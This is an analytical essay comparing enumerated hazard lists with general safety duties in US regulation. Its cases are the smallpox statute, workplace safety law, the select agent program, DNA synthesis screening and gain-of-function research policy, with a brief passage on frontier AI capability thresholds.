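# Enumerated hazard lists and general safety duties in technology regulation

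## What separates a hazard list from a general safety duty?

Laws that protect people from dangerous technology generally either name the dangerous thing and control it, or require whoever creates a risk to find the dangers and deal with them. American federal law has a clear example of each.

In 2004 Congress made it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess, transfer or use variola virus, the cause of smallpox, except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, carries a minimum of 25 years in prison. The ban covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of the variola major virus that has more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of variola major or its close relative variola minor.

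The other example, *Duties of employers and employees* (2021), is a section of the U.S. Code that dates from 1970. It requires every employer to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring employees, or are likely to. This clause names no hazards, so it can apply to an unguarded saw or to a chemical first synthesized after 1970, provided that the employer or its industry knows of the danger. The same section also requires employers to follow the government's specific safety standards, so one statute can contain both forms.

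A hazard list is a legal instrument that applies only to the substances, items, activities or capabilities it names or defines by a measurable threshold. The smallpox provision is a hazard list with a single subject, but most are longer. The eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, the federal list of pathogens and toxins under special laboratory controls, has 36 entries. A general duty, such as the employers' clause, is an obligation to keep people safe from a broad class of harm, and it does not name each hazard.

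A hazard list and a general safety duty differ in practice in what someone must find out to know whether the law applies. Under a list, they must determine whether something is on it, which can be hard. The Department of Health and Human Services faced this problem with cowpox and vaccinia, natural relatives of smallpox that researchers use to develop vaccines. Scientists had no agreed way to interpret figures for shared genes, and by at least one method these viruses might have exceeded the 85 percent threshold in a law against smallpox, so vaccine researchers had some reason to fear the law. The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) concluded that "derivative" covers only viruses that people make from variola, which excludes natural relatives whatever their percentage. It considered how dangerous those viruses are only as evidence of what Congress had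 meant. A federal biosecurity advisory board had already recommended repealing the law in 2006, arguing that gene-sequence similarity alone cannot meaningfully define an agent.

Under a general duty, the parties argue about whether a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone and whether the employer or the industry knew about it. They don't need to settle what the hazard is called.

Which hazards a rule covers is separate from what it requires the regulated party to do about them. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to explain the second. A regulator can order the owner to install a one-metre rail along the edge. This is a prescriptive rule, because it tells the regulated party which measure to take. The regulator can instead order the owner to prevent people from falling over. This is goal-based regulation,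 which sets the safety outcome and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means.

The word "justify" matters in that definition. Penny and colleagues were describing draft British requirements for air traffic control software, which required the supplier not only to make a safe product but also to give the regulator arguments and evidence that the remaining risks were tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this British test, a risk must be reduced until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The requirements set five levels of rigor for the evidence, with higher levels for functions on which safety depended more. A safety case is a document that presents such an argument and its evidence for a particular system in a particular use. The American employers' clause also sets a broad outcome, but it does not require the employer to submit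 such an argument in advance.

### Four designs

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, developed a finer classification in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The federal pipeline safety agency had sponsored the study to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. The committee found that it first had to define those terms, and it ended up setting them aside.

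Its scheme sorts any binding command along two dimensions. A command can require a firm to take or avoid some action (means), or to achieve or avoid some result (ends). It can also aim at one contributor to the problem that worries the regulator (micro), or at that problem as a whole (macro). The combinations give four designs, and the committee's own examples fill the cells:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
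| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a certain level |
| **Macro** | Establish and carry out a safety management program | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

The committee used car regulation to explain the distinction between micro and macro, which is probably the less familiar of the two. American regulators address crashes through hundreds of separate vehicle standards, on lighting, braking, occupant protection and so on, each aimed at one link in the causal chain that leads to a death. For fuel economy, they require each manufacturer to reach a specified average across its whole fleet, which its engineers can do by changing weight, engine size, aerodynamics or the mix of models on sale.

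Macro-ends commands look least like ordinary regulation because they prescribe no preventive steps. They rely on the penalty or liability that follows harm. The prospect of liability can still change what people do beforehand. For example, it can get building maintenance staff to put out wet-floor signs about as well as a rule requiring the signs could.

The scheme has no separate category for hazard lists because it sorts commands by what they require, whereas a list determines when a command applies. The smallpox ban counts as micro-means because it forbids particular acts involving one source of harm. But a list or threshold can also trigger a much broader duty. In 2000 the US pipeline regulator began to require "integrity management" programs, in which operators look for defects and other risks in their own lines and prioritize repairs. The first rule covered hazardous-liquid operators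 with 500 or more miles of pipeline, and the programs had to protect defined "high-consequence areas" where a release could seriously harm people or natural resources. The mileage threshold and the definition of these areas determined when the rule applied, but the operators it covered had to search for risks that the regulator had not identified.

### Why the usual labels mislead

The committee dropped the usual labels because different people at its meetings described the same regulation as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based or performance-based. "Prescriptive" generally meant a rule that mandates a particular measure, such as an order that a power plant install a scrubber to remove sulfur. Some people applied the word to any rule that left firms little choice, including an emissions limit that only one technology could meet. People often used it critically, together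 with "one-size-fits-all".

The term "performance-based" caused more trouble. Most of the Transportation Research Board committee took it to mean a required result, such as a sulfur limit that a plant may meet by burning cleaner coal, fitting a scrubber or converting energy more efficiently. The US pipeline and offshore regulators used it for duties to run a risk-management system. Many committee members began the study believing that those duties required certain safety outcomes, and learned that they did not. The committee offered two explanations for the confusion. Management duties resemble outcome standards because they leave firms a lot of freedom. Also, "performance" was so well regarded in government that calling a reform "performance-based" presumably made it easier to get accepted.

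The committee classed the typical management duty as macro-means because it requires a firm to take actions that address the whole risk of its operation. The firm must analyze the risks of its own operations, evaluate possible controls, put the chosen ones into effect, write down its safety rules and train people in them. Often it must also audit the program and revise it at intervals. The duty seldom sets a maximum number of leaks or blowouts. An operator with a sound program may therefore have complied with this duty despite a blowout, whatever other laws it has broken, while an operator with no program breaks the rule even after twenty years without an accident. The firm must have the program even if its managers have devised a better approach.

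Outcome requirements are difficult to write for catastrophes, which are so rare that it is seldom possible to tell from accident figures whether the risk has gone up or down. Management duties rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even where nobody can demonstrate the reduction.

The committee classed goal-based and safety case regulation as macro-means, together with management duties, and general duties as macro-ends. Although preventing falls from a cliff is an end, the classification mostly makes sense because the operator must give the regulator an argument with evidence. Producing that argument is an action the regulator can check before anybody falls. Under a bare general duty, the operator may not have to explain itself until an inspector calls or someone gets hurt.

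### Hazards the authors did not provide for

All of these designs eventually meet an unforeseen hazard, meaning one that the rule's drafters did not provide for, though other people may have seen it coming for years. Such a gap can arise in four ways.

A hazard may closely resemble a listed one without being on the list. For example, a laboratory could insert virulence genes from the original SARS virus, which is a select agent, into the virus that causes COVID-19, which is not. The eCFR now has a separate entry for such hybrids. Or the people who wrote the list may have known of the hazard and judged it too unlikely to plan for, as with a tsunami higher than a coastal nuclear plant was designed to withstand. Such a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

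A hazard can also arise from a combination of familiar things. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accidents" in 1984 for disasters in which small failures, none devastating alone, combine to defeat the safety devices. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, investigators faulted US offshore rules for focusing on individual risk factors and neglecting interactions between equipment and crews. The last possibility is a new kind of hazard. X-rays burned some of their first users within about a year of their discovery in 1895, and no earlier safety law could have listed them as a hazard.

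Different gaps in a hazard list need different repairs. Regulators can cover a hybrid virus by adding a line to a regulation. If the drafters dismissed a known hazard, such as a tsunami, as improbable, regulators have to reassess its probability and usually how much to spend on protection. When a hazard comes from a combination, each component may already have its own rule, so adding an entry for another component might change nothing. For a new kind of hazard, scientists may have to work out what is causing the injuries before anyone can draft an entry.

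An event can fit more than one category. Deepwater Horizon could also go under "too unlikely", since many observers before it had presumed that the American offshore regime was working.

We can compare regimes as different as those for smallpox and offshore drilling by asking how the new hazard was noticed, how long it took before a specific rule covered it, and what protected people in the meantime.

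How long a regulator takes to address a hazard depends heavily on the starting date used. In the mid-1990s the US offshore regulator began encouraging companies to adopt a voluntary industry practice for safety management. It proposed a compulsory version in 2006 and completed the rule in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout but roughly fifteen years after it first encouraged the practice. In the interval, protection came from the existing detailed rules, the voluntary practice, and a 1998 requirement that deepwater operators submit a plan summarizing how they would identify and reduce the risk of uncontrolled releases. Elsewhere, a general duty or the fear of a lawsuit might provide the interim protection, and sometimes only luck prevents harm.

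Companies that build advanced AI systems have mostly relied on something close to a list. A capability threshold is a level of a named AI capability at which a developer commits to, or the law requires, further safety measures. Such thresholds are the first common element in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lists identifying dangerous capability levels first among its core components, and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of one model against these levels for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Capability thresholds are fairly similar to the smallpox provision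 because someone names the danger in advance and sets the level at which extra obligations begin. A model that is dangerous in a way nobody named could stay below every threshold. Capabilities are also harder to detect than listed pathogens, because a laboratory can sequence a virus, whereas testers have to draw a capability out of a model and can miss it if their attempt is weak.

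## When does it pay to write rules in advance?

In 2004, Congress put an 85 percent threshold into the smallpox law to try to settle in advance which viruses the law would cover. When it required employers to remove recognized hazards, it left officials and judges to decide most of what that duty covers, one workplace at a time. Legal theorists call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if somebody, typically a court, settles it afterwards. A hazard list is therefore a rule about what a law covers, and a general duty is a standard. (The "safety standards" that American workplace regulators issue are mostly rules in this sense.)

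In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow treated the choice mainly as a question of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to do the research first. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one, and any court that later judges them, must work out what it requires. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If thousands of firms store the same solvent, having an agency work out how to store it safely is less wasteful than having each firm hire a chemist to do so. If only one firm stores it, the agency's research may cost more than it saves.

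Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. If a standard is vague, a firm may guess what it requires rather than pay for advice.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 10 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 2 to write and 3 per application. For *n* applications, the rule costs 10 + *n* and the standard costs 2 + 3*n*. Both cost 14 at four applications, so the rule is cheaper only if it is applied more than four times.

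The rule may also fail to cover a hazard. Let *p* be the probability that such a hazard appears during the life of the law, and *D* the damage it does before anyone amends the rule. Assume for now that the standard would have prevented all of this damage. The rule then costs 10 + *n* + *pD*, and the break-even point rises to 4 + *pD*/2 applications. With a 10 percent chance of damage worth 100, the expected loss is 10 and the rule needs nine applications to break even. With a 1 percent chance of damage worth 10,000, the expected loss is 100 and it needs 54. Only the product of probability and damage matters here, so an unlikely hazard can raise the break-even point more than a likely one if it does enough damage.

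Lawmakers can also write both. That costs 12, and if firms use the rule in ordinary cases and the standard only for the new hazard, the total is about 12 + *n*:

| Applications | Rule, nothing missed | Standard | Rule, expected loss of 10 | Rule and standard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 9 | 19 | 29 | 29 | 21 |
| 20 | 30 | 62 | 40 | 32 |

When the rule misses a hazard, the combination is better than the rule alone at any volume, and better than the standard alone above five applications. This may be one reason mixtures are common. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that regulators rarely use either approach alone. But firms save only if they can treat compliance with the rule as good enough in ordinary cases. If they must also check the standard every time, each application costs 4, and they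 would be better off with the standard alone.

The example also depends on other assumptions, such as how much of the damage from a new hazard a general duty prevents. The duty does not prevent all of it. If nobody in the industry has noticed the danger, the duty may prevent almost none, and the break-even point moves back toward four.

The example also assumes that the missed hazard turns up only once. In an industry that keeps introducing new chemicals, every application might carry its own chance of involving a hazard the rule misses. The rule saves 2 per application, so if the expected loss from missed hazards is 2 or more per application, the rule never does better than the standard, however often people use it.

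The damage also depends on how long it takes to amend the rule. An unlisted hazard that does 5 units of damage a month does 100 units if the amendment takes twenty months and 50 if it takes ten. Relying on a list is therefore safer when the regulator can amend it quickly.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to conduct that does not threaten the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive when it fails to apply to conduct that does. Unforeseen hazards usually make a rule under-inclusive. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing the rule more broadly, but they then risk forbidding harmless conduct.

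The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) introduces the subject with a well-known disagreement between American judges over an over-inclusive safety rule. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver at a railroad crossing who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. The rule was clear, but seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that following it can be useless or even dangerous, since a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the car.

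Colin Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, broke "precision" into three qualities that people tend to run together. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone shares. It is accessible if people can apply it without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results that the policymaker wanted. Diver illustrated them with three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire:

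| Version | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Everyone knows what it means | Grounds safe pilots over 60 and may let unsafe younger ones fly |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Close to the actual aim | People will disagree about "unreasonable" |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match an entry in a set of tables | Objective, and possibly accurate | Laborious to apply |

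If an age limit for pilots exempts those who are "robust", someone still has to choose between defining "robust" in advance and judging it case by case. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps little unless the drafter also says how much weight each factor gets.

The tables are as much a rule as the age limit. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. This distinction is needed to judge rules fairly, because critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard and then blame the crudeness on the rule's having been written early. Standards produce errors too. In Diver's terms, a more transparent rule may replace misapplication, where officials misread a vague command, with misspecification, where the drafter wrote down the wrong thing.

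Diver added up the costs of compliance, misclassification, rulemaking and enforcement, and concluded that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. Transparent rules generally suit offenses that are easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and agencies with large, scattered inspection staffs, such as workplace safety agencies. Licensing generally calls for more flexible criteria, because the official is usually predicting the outcome of something large and complicated. Legislatures tend toward vague wording because more members can agree to it.

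### Open texture

More detailed rules cannot fully solve the problem of unforeseen hazards. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In Hart's example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Any general word has clear cases and doubtful ones, which Hart called the "open texture" of law. Rules for interpreting rules do not remove this open texture, because they also consist of general words.

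Perfect language would not help much either, since lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not thought of. Whoever banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but had not decided whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of children in toy cars. The smallpox law's trouble with vaccinia looks similar. Congress had clearly decided to keep variola out of private hands, but there is little sign that it had decided how much vaccine research to give up to do so.

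Officials can fix the meaning of "vehicle" rigidly, but Hart objected that they would then be settling future questions "in the dark". Brian Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) notes that Hart counted some openness as an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations that its drafters did not foresee.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, doubted that words alone settle even the clear cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined a group that wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether a ban on vehicles should cover it without asking what the ban is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes this as a challenge to the idea that a rule's language alone could ever determine a legal outcome. If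 Fuller was right, a regulator needs to know a hazard list's purpose even to apply it to the items it names.

Hart still thought that fixed rules work well over large areas of life, wherever one easily identified feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. Killing is the clearest example, and its exceptions, such as self-defense, are few and simple to describe. Private possession of smallpox probably meets this condition too, but exposure to an industrial solvent mostly does not, because the danger depends on dose, ventilation and what else is in the room. For such matters, Hart described two other methods. A legislature can require something general, such as "safe systems of work", and have an agency spell out what this means for each industry before anyone is punished. Or it can require reasonable care and let courts correct those who get it wrong.

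### Do precise rules make the law more certain?

*Rules and Principles* (2002), by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, disputes the assumption made so far that rules at least tell people where they stand. Braithwaite accepted that rules give more certainty than principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but argued that principles can give more when the conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved.

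A well-advised firm can arrange its affairs to fall just outside a precise rule. Lawmakers then write another rule to close the gap, which creates new gaps, and eventually the rules overlap or conflict. Tax law is a familiar example. An inspector who must check hundreds of rules will in practice check only some of them, and which ones may depend on the inspector, so the outcome can be hard to predict even when each rule is clear. Braithwaite favored binding principles supported by non-binding rules, which show people what normally complies without letting them use the exact wording to evade the principles.

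According to a Star Tribune review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody*, Australia replaced hundreds of detailed nursing home rules with broad principles after a series of scandals. The government asked for a "homelike environment" instead of prescribing, say, 80 square feet of floor per resident. Regulatory experts were alarmed, but the homes measurably improved. This is decent evidence that managers can act sensibly on a broad principle. It is weaker evidence about legal certainty, because care can improve without the law becoming more predictable. Public attention after the scandals might also have improved the homes without the rule change.

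Those who value advance notice reply that a firm needs to know what the law requires before it builds a factory, and that it gains little from learning that inspectors will probably agree with one another later. In *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law*, the British judge Lord Sales (2025) cited the sociologist Max Weber's point that stable, predictable law has significant economic benefits. In a later lecture, Sales (2025) added that certainty protects citizens from capricious officials, though both lectures argue for balancing certainty with flexibility. American courts have similarly required fair notice before the government penalizes an employer under the general duty clause.

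I doubt either side can win this in the abstract, because they measure certainty at different moments.

Braithwaite was mostly concerned with whether the law treats similar conduct alike once officials examine it, while the reply concerns what a firm can know beforehand. Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) calls the usual arguments from certainty "frequently overstated" and concentrates on rules as a way of allocating power. Whoever writes a hazard list decides what is dangerous, whereas under a general duty the company decides first, followed by inspectors and courts.

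### When the first case is a disaster

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a strong case for leaving new technology to general law. Legislators cannot gather the information they need to write good rules for a fast-moving field, and American rulemaking has become so laborious that agencies struggle to update existing ones. The law of fraud, contract and injury already applies to new inventions, and judges can adapt it case by case.

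Letting courts work out what a general duty requires works best when harms are small enough to learn from. Negligence law became detailed because courts decided many accident cases. A type of disaster that happens once in thirty years gives them very few cases, and people may die before the first judgment.

Liability also deters much less when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a process with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth twenty times its price to society, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

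Kaplow's frequency argument is misleading for rare catastrophes if the standard gets its content only after the harm. The argument seems to favor standards for rare events because few people will ever apply a rule written for them. The need to act early does not by itself favor a hazard list, because inspectors can enforce a general duty before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can bar an operator from starting work until it produces a convincing safety case. Both approaches take skilled people and cost more per application than checking a list. They are most useful when lawmakers know that an activity could be disastrous but cannot say in advance how.

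### Predictions for the cases

If Kaplow was right that rules are more worthwhile for problems that arise often, specific rules should accumulate alongside general duties. Regulators would use the general duty for a hazard's first few appearances, then write a rule once the hazard was common enough to justify the research. Some proposals for AI regulation also rely on this sequence. If a regulator used only its general duty for decades against a common, well-understood hazard, that would be evidence against Kaplow's view or a sign that rulemaking had become very expensive.

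Lists will probably keep working well where hazards change slowly, as pathogens mostly did before genetic engineering. In faster fields, they are likely to need either constant amendment or a catch-all control, a clause that covers unlisted items because of their intended use or user. If Braithwaite was right, companies with a lot of money at stake will probably also design products to fall just outside the definitions.

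A general duty should help most with hazards similar to known ones, which a competent firm would recognize without being told, and least with new kinds of hazard. If experts have dismissed a danger as too unlikely, a general duty should make a difference only if someone is required to keep reassessing its likelihood.

Industries that could cause a catastrophe should rely more on permission and proof of safety before operations begin than on lawsuits afterwards. If they rely only on a list of hazards, a missing hazard should tend to be added after it has caused a disaster, and people have the least protection until it is added.

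## How do pathogen lists cope with organisms that are not on them?

If lists work best where hazards change slowly, a list of pathogens should be one of the easier ones to maintain. The main American list is part of the select agent program, which controls who may hold the listed organisms and toxins.

Congress built the program in response to two crimes. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he ordered them. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 then directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. A laboratory that already held a listed agent didn't have to report it unless it shipped the agent. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists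 and senators, and five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the controls to possession and use. It also gave the Department of Agriculture a parallel list for threats to animals and plants.

### What listing does

The 2002 act requires the health secretary to consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work. The secretary may add other criteria. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the health department's side of the program, and in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) it also considered how easily someone could produce an agent and how much it would burden the health care system.

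A laboratory must register before holding a listed agent, and unregistered possession is a crime. The FBI vets each person who will have access. The laboratory must also appoint a responsible official, write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. Since 2012 the agencies have put the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess whether staff are trustworthy before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and install stronger physical barriers.

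These duties don't apply to an organism outside the list, however dangerous it is. Federal law still bans biological weapons made from any organism, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its lists of chemicals with a general prohibition. But that ban depends on the holder's purpose, so it does little to prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories.

### How fast the list changes

The virus that causes SARS spread internationally in early 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. Within about a year, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing had caught it at work, and the Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one worker's mother. CDC proposed listing the virus in 2009 and listed it in October 2012, more than nine years after the outbreak. The hazard was already well known, so the delay came from the process of adding it to the list.

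In the meantime, American laboratories relied mostly on CDC's biosafety recommendations, which advised high containment for work with the live SARS virus. Import permits and federal research grant conditions added some control, but none of these measures gave the government a complete register of who held the virus. No SARS outbreak is known to have started in an American laboratory in those years, but so few laboratories worked on the virus that this is weak evidence that the voluntary system was adequate.

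CDC moved much faster on laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. It listed them on November 17, 2021, less than two years after scientists identified the COVID-19 virus. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public is invited to comment. The gap in the list was also easy to describe. Listing the COVID-19 virus itself would have achieved little, because it was circulating everywhere by the time anyone could have listed it.

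Congress expected the list to become outdated and required both departments to review and republish it at least every two years. The most recent review took nearly five years. The departments asked for comments on March 17, 2020, and an advisory committee of federal experts met seven times between June and December of that year. The departments did not publish a formal proposal until January 30, 2024, and the changes took effect on January 16, 2025. The pandemic probably caused part of the delay, because CDC had more urgent work.

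The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) pointed out in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) that it had started the review within two years of completing the previous one, so the two-year deadline apparently affects when a review begins more than when it ends.

The delay is more striking because the main change had so little opposition. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that mainly infects livestock, and only two wanted to keep them. If the ordinary procedure takes that long for a nearly unanimous change, people can't count on it to protect them in time from a new organism, and they depend instead on the agency's willingness to use the emergency procedure.

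### Why agents come off

The 2025 changes removed five agents: three species of *Brucella*, the virus that causes African horse sickness, and a mildew that attacks crops. The *Brucella* species came off the list because they rarely kill people or spread from person to person, and antibiotics work against them.

The decision on African horse sickness was closer. One commenter objected that the disease kills a high proportion of infected animals, that insects able to carry it live in the United States, and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS agreed that the disease is deadly, but replied that the legal test is whether someone would be likely to use the virus as a weapon. An attacker would have trouble infecting many horses because the virus needs insects to spread, and vaccines exist abroad. A dangerous pathogen can therefore be left off the list.

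Listing also creates a burden, mainly for the people studying the disease. Researchers and livestock groups told the agencies that the controls had slowed work on vaccines and diagnostic tests for *Brucella* and had discouraged scientists from entering the field. APHIS agreed that the controls were a burden. Since 2018 the agricultural statute has required the department to consider whether listing would substantially harm research on a disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The corresponding health statute has no such criterion, although its catch-all wording probably allows HHS to consider the same thing.

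Regulators cannot easily solve the problem of unlisted organisms by listing everything that might be dangerous, because listing an agent could delay a vaccine that would have made it less dangerous. In the same review, CDC proposed leaving four hantaviruses, which rodents carry, off the list.

Some protections remain after an agent is removed from the list. APHIS noted that delisting leaves the recommended biosafety level for laboratory work unchanged, and *Brucella* researchers said they had no concerns about keeping their existing containment practices. Delisting does end the registration, vetting and security requirements. The review also moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, which has tighter controls, and HHS dropped a plan to take the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of that tier, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

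### Could gene sequences replace names?

The select agent list consists mostly of names, which depend on how biologists classify organisms. Among other changes, the 2025 revision reworded the entry for Ebola virus after an international committee revised its taxonomy. Genetic engineering creates a harder problem, because a laboratory can make an organism that has no settled name.

One possible solution is to define the list by genetic sequence. In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a committee of the US National Research Council considered an ambitious version of this idea, in which a regulator would predict from an organism's genome whether it was dangerous enough to control. The committee concluded that nobody could do this reliably, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. The traits that matter, such as the ability to cause disease and to spread, arise from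 many genes acting together in a particular host and environment.

Even a perfect prediction of those traits would not determine what belongs on the list, because the statutory criteria include whether treatments exist, which cannot be read from a genome. The *Brucella* decision depended partly on antibiotics, so a new drug could justify removing an organism whose sequence had not changed.

The committee proposed a more modest system, in which experts would collect the genomes of listed agents and their harmless relatives and use them to decide which group a new sequence belongs to. This would be less arbitrary than the single percentage in the smallpox law and would make existing entries clearer, but it could not detect a dangerous organism unlike anything on the list. The committee suggested a separate "yellow flag" system for those organisms, in which experts would look more closely at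 certain sequences without automatically applying the select agent rules.

Biological prediction has improved a great deal since 2010, but the select agent program still regulates by name.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order now use something like the yellow flag system. In 2002, researchers built poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA, which showed that a person might obtain a pathogen without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Several firms formed a consortium in 2009 to check customers and the sequences they ordered, and HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

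That guidance focused on sequences unique to select agents, so gaps in the government's list carried over into screening. In 2023, HHS broadened its definition of a "sequence of concern" to include sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity even if they come from an unlisted organism, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists.

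On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the government's 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with approved software and verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it, and will test the software by trying to defeat it. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

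With one technical agency maintaining and testing the list, updates should be faster than under the select agent program. But NIST's work depends on available funding, and the policy does not bind suppliers that sell only to private customers. Those suppliers can undercut competitors who pay for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports industry support for a legal requirement, which this price competition probably helps explain. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees.

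### From listed agents to listed outcomes

The select agent rules mostly control who holds a pathogen, while a parallel set of policies controls what researchers do with it. These policies deal with "dual-use" research, which could help people or be misused to harm them, and with "gain-of-function" research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Most such work is harmless, and the policies are aimed at the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

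In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The government issued its first oversight policy the following March. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and a project needed special review only if it involved one of each. The SARS virus was not among the 15. When concern about coronavirus and influenza experiments grew in 2014, the government paused funding for some of them outside that policy. Later policies progressively relaxed the requirement that an organism be on a list:

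| Policy | Organisms covered | What brought a project under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment |
| 2017 (HHS only) | Any pathogen likely to be able to cause a pandemic | Making it more transmissible or more virulent |
| 2024 | All select agents and other high-risk pathogens, plus any pathogen that might be made capable of causing a pandemic | A revised set of experimental outcomes |
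| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had already drawn up procedures to comply with the 2024 policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, withdrew its instructions for carrying out that policy.

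The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months late. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". This is only partly true, because the policy drops the list of organisms but keeps a list of hazardous activities. Its seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, repeat the seven kinds of experiment from 2012 in nearly the same words. Being unlisted no longer exempts an organism from review, but a dangerous experiment might still escape review if it is of a kind not on the list.

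The drafters seem to have known about this limitation. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might threaten much of the living world. Making one might not count as enhancing an existing agent, and a footnote adds their creation to the first outcome by name. This rule came about nineteen months after the warning. Nobody was close to making such an organism, so the delay exposed the public to little danger.

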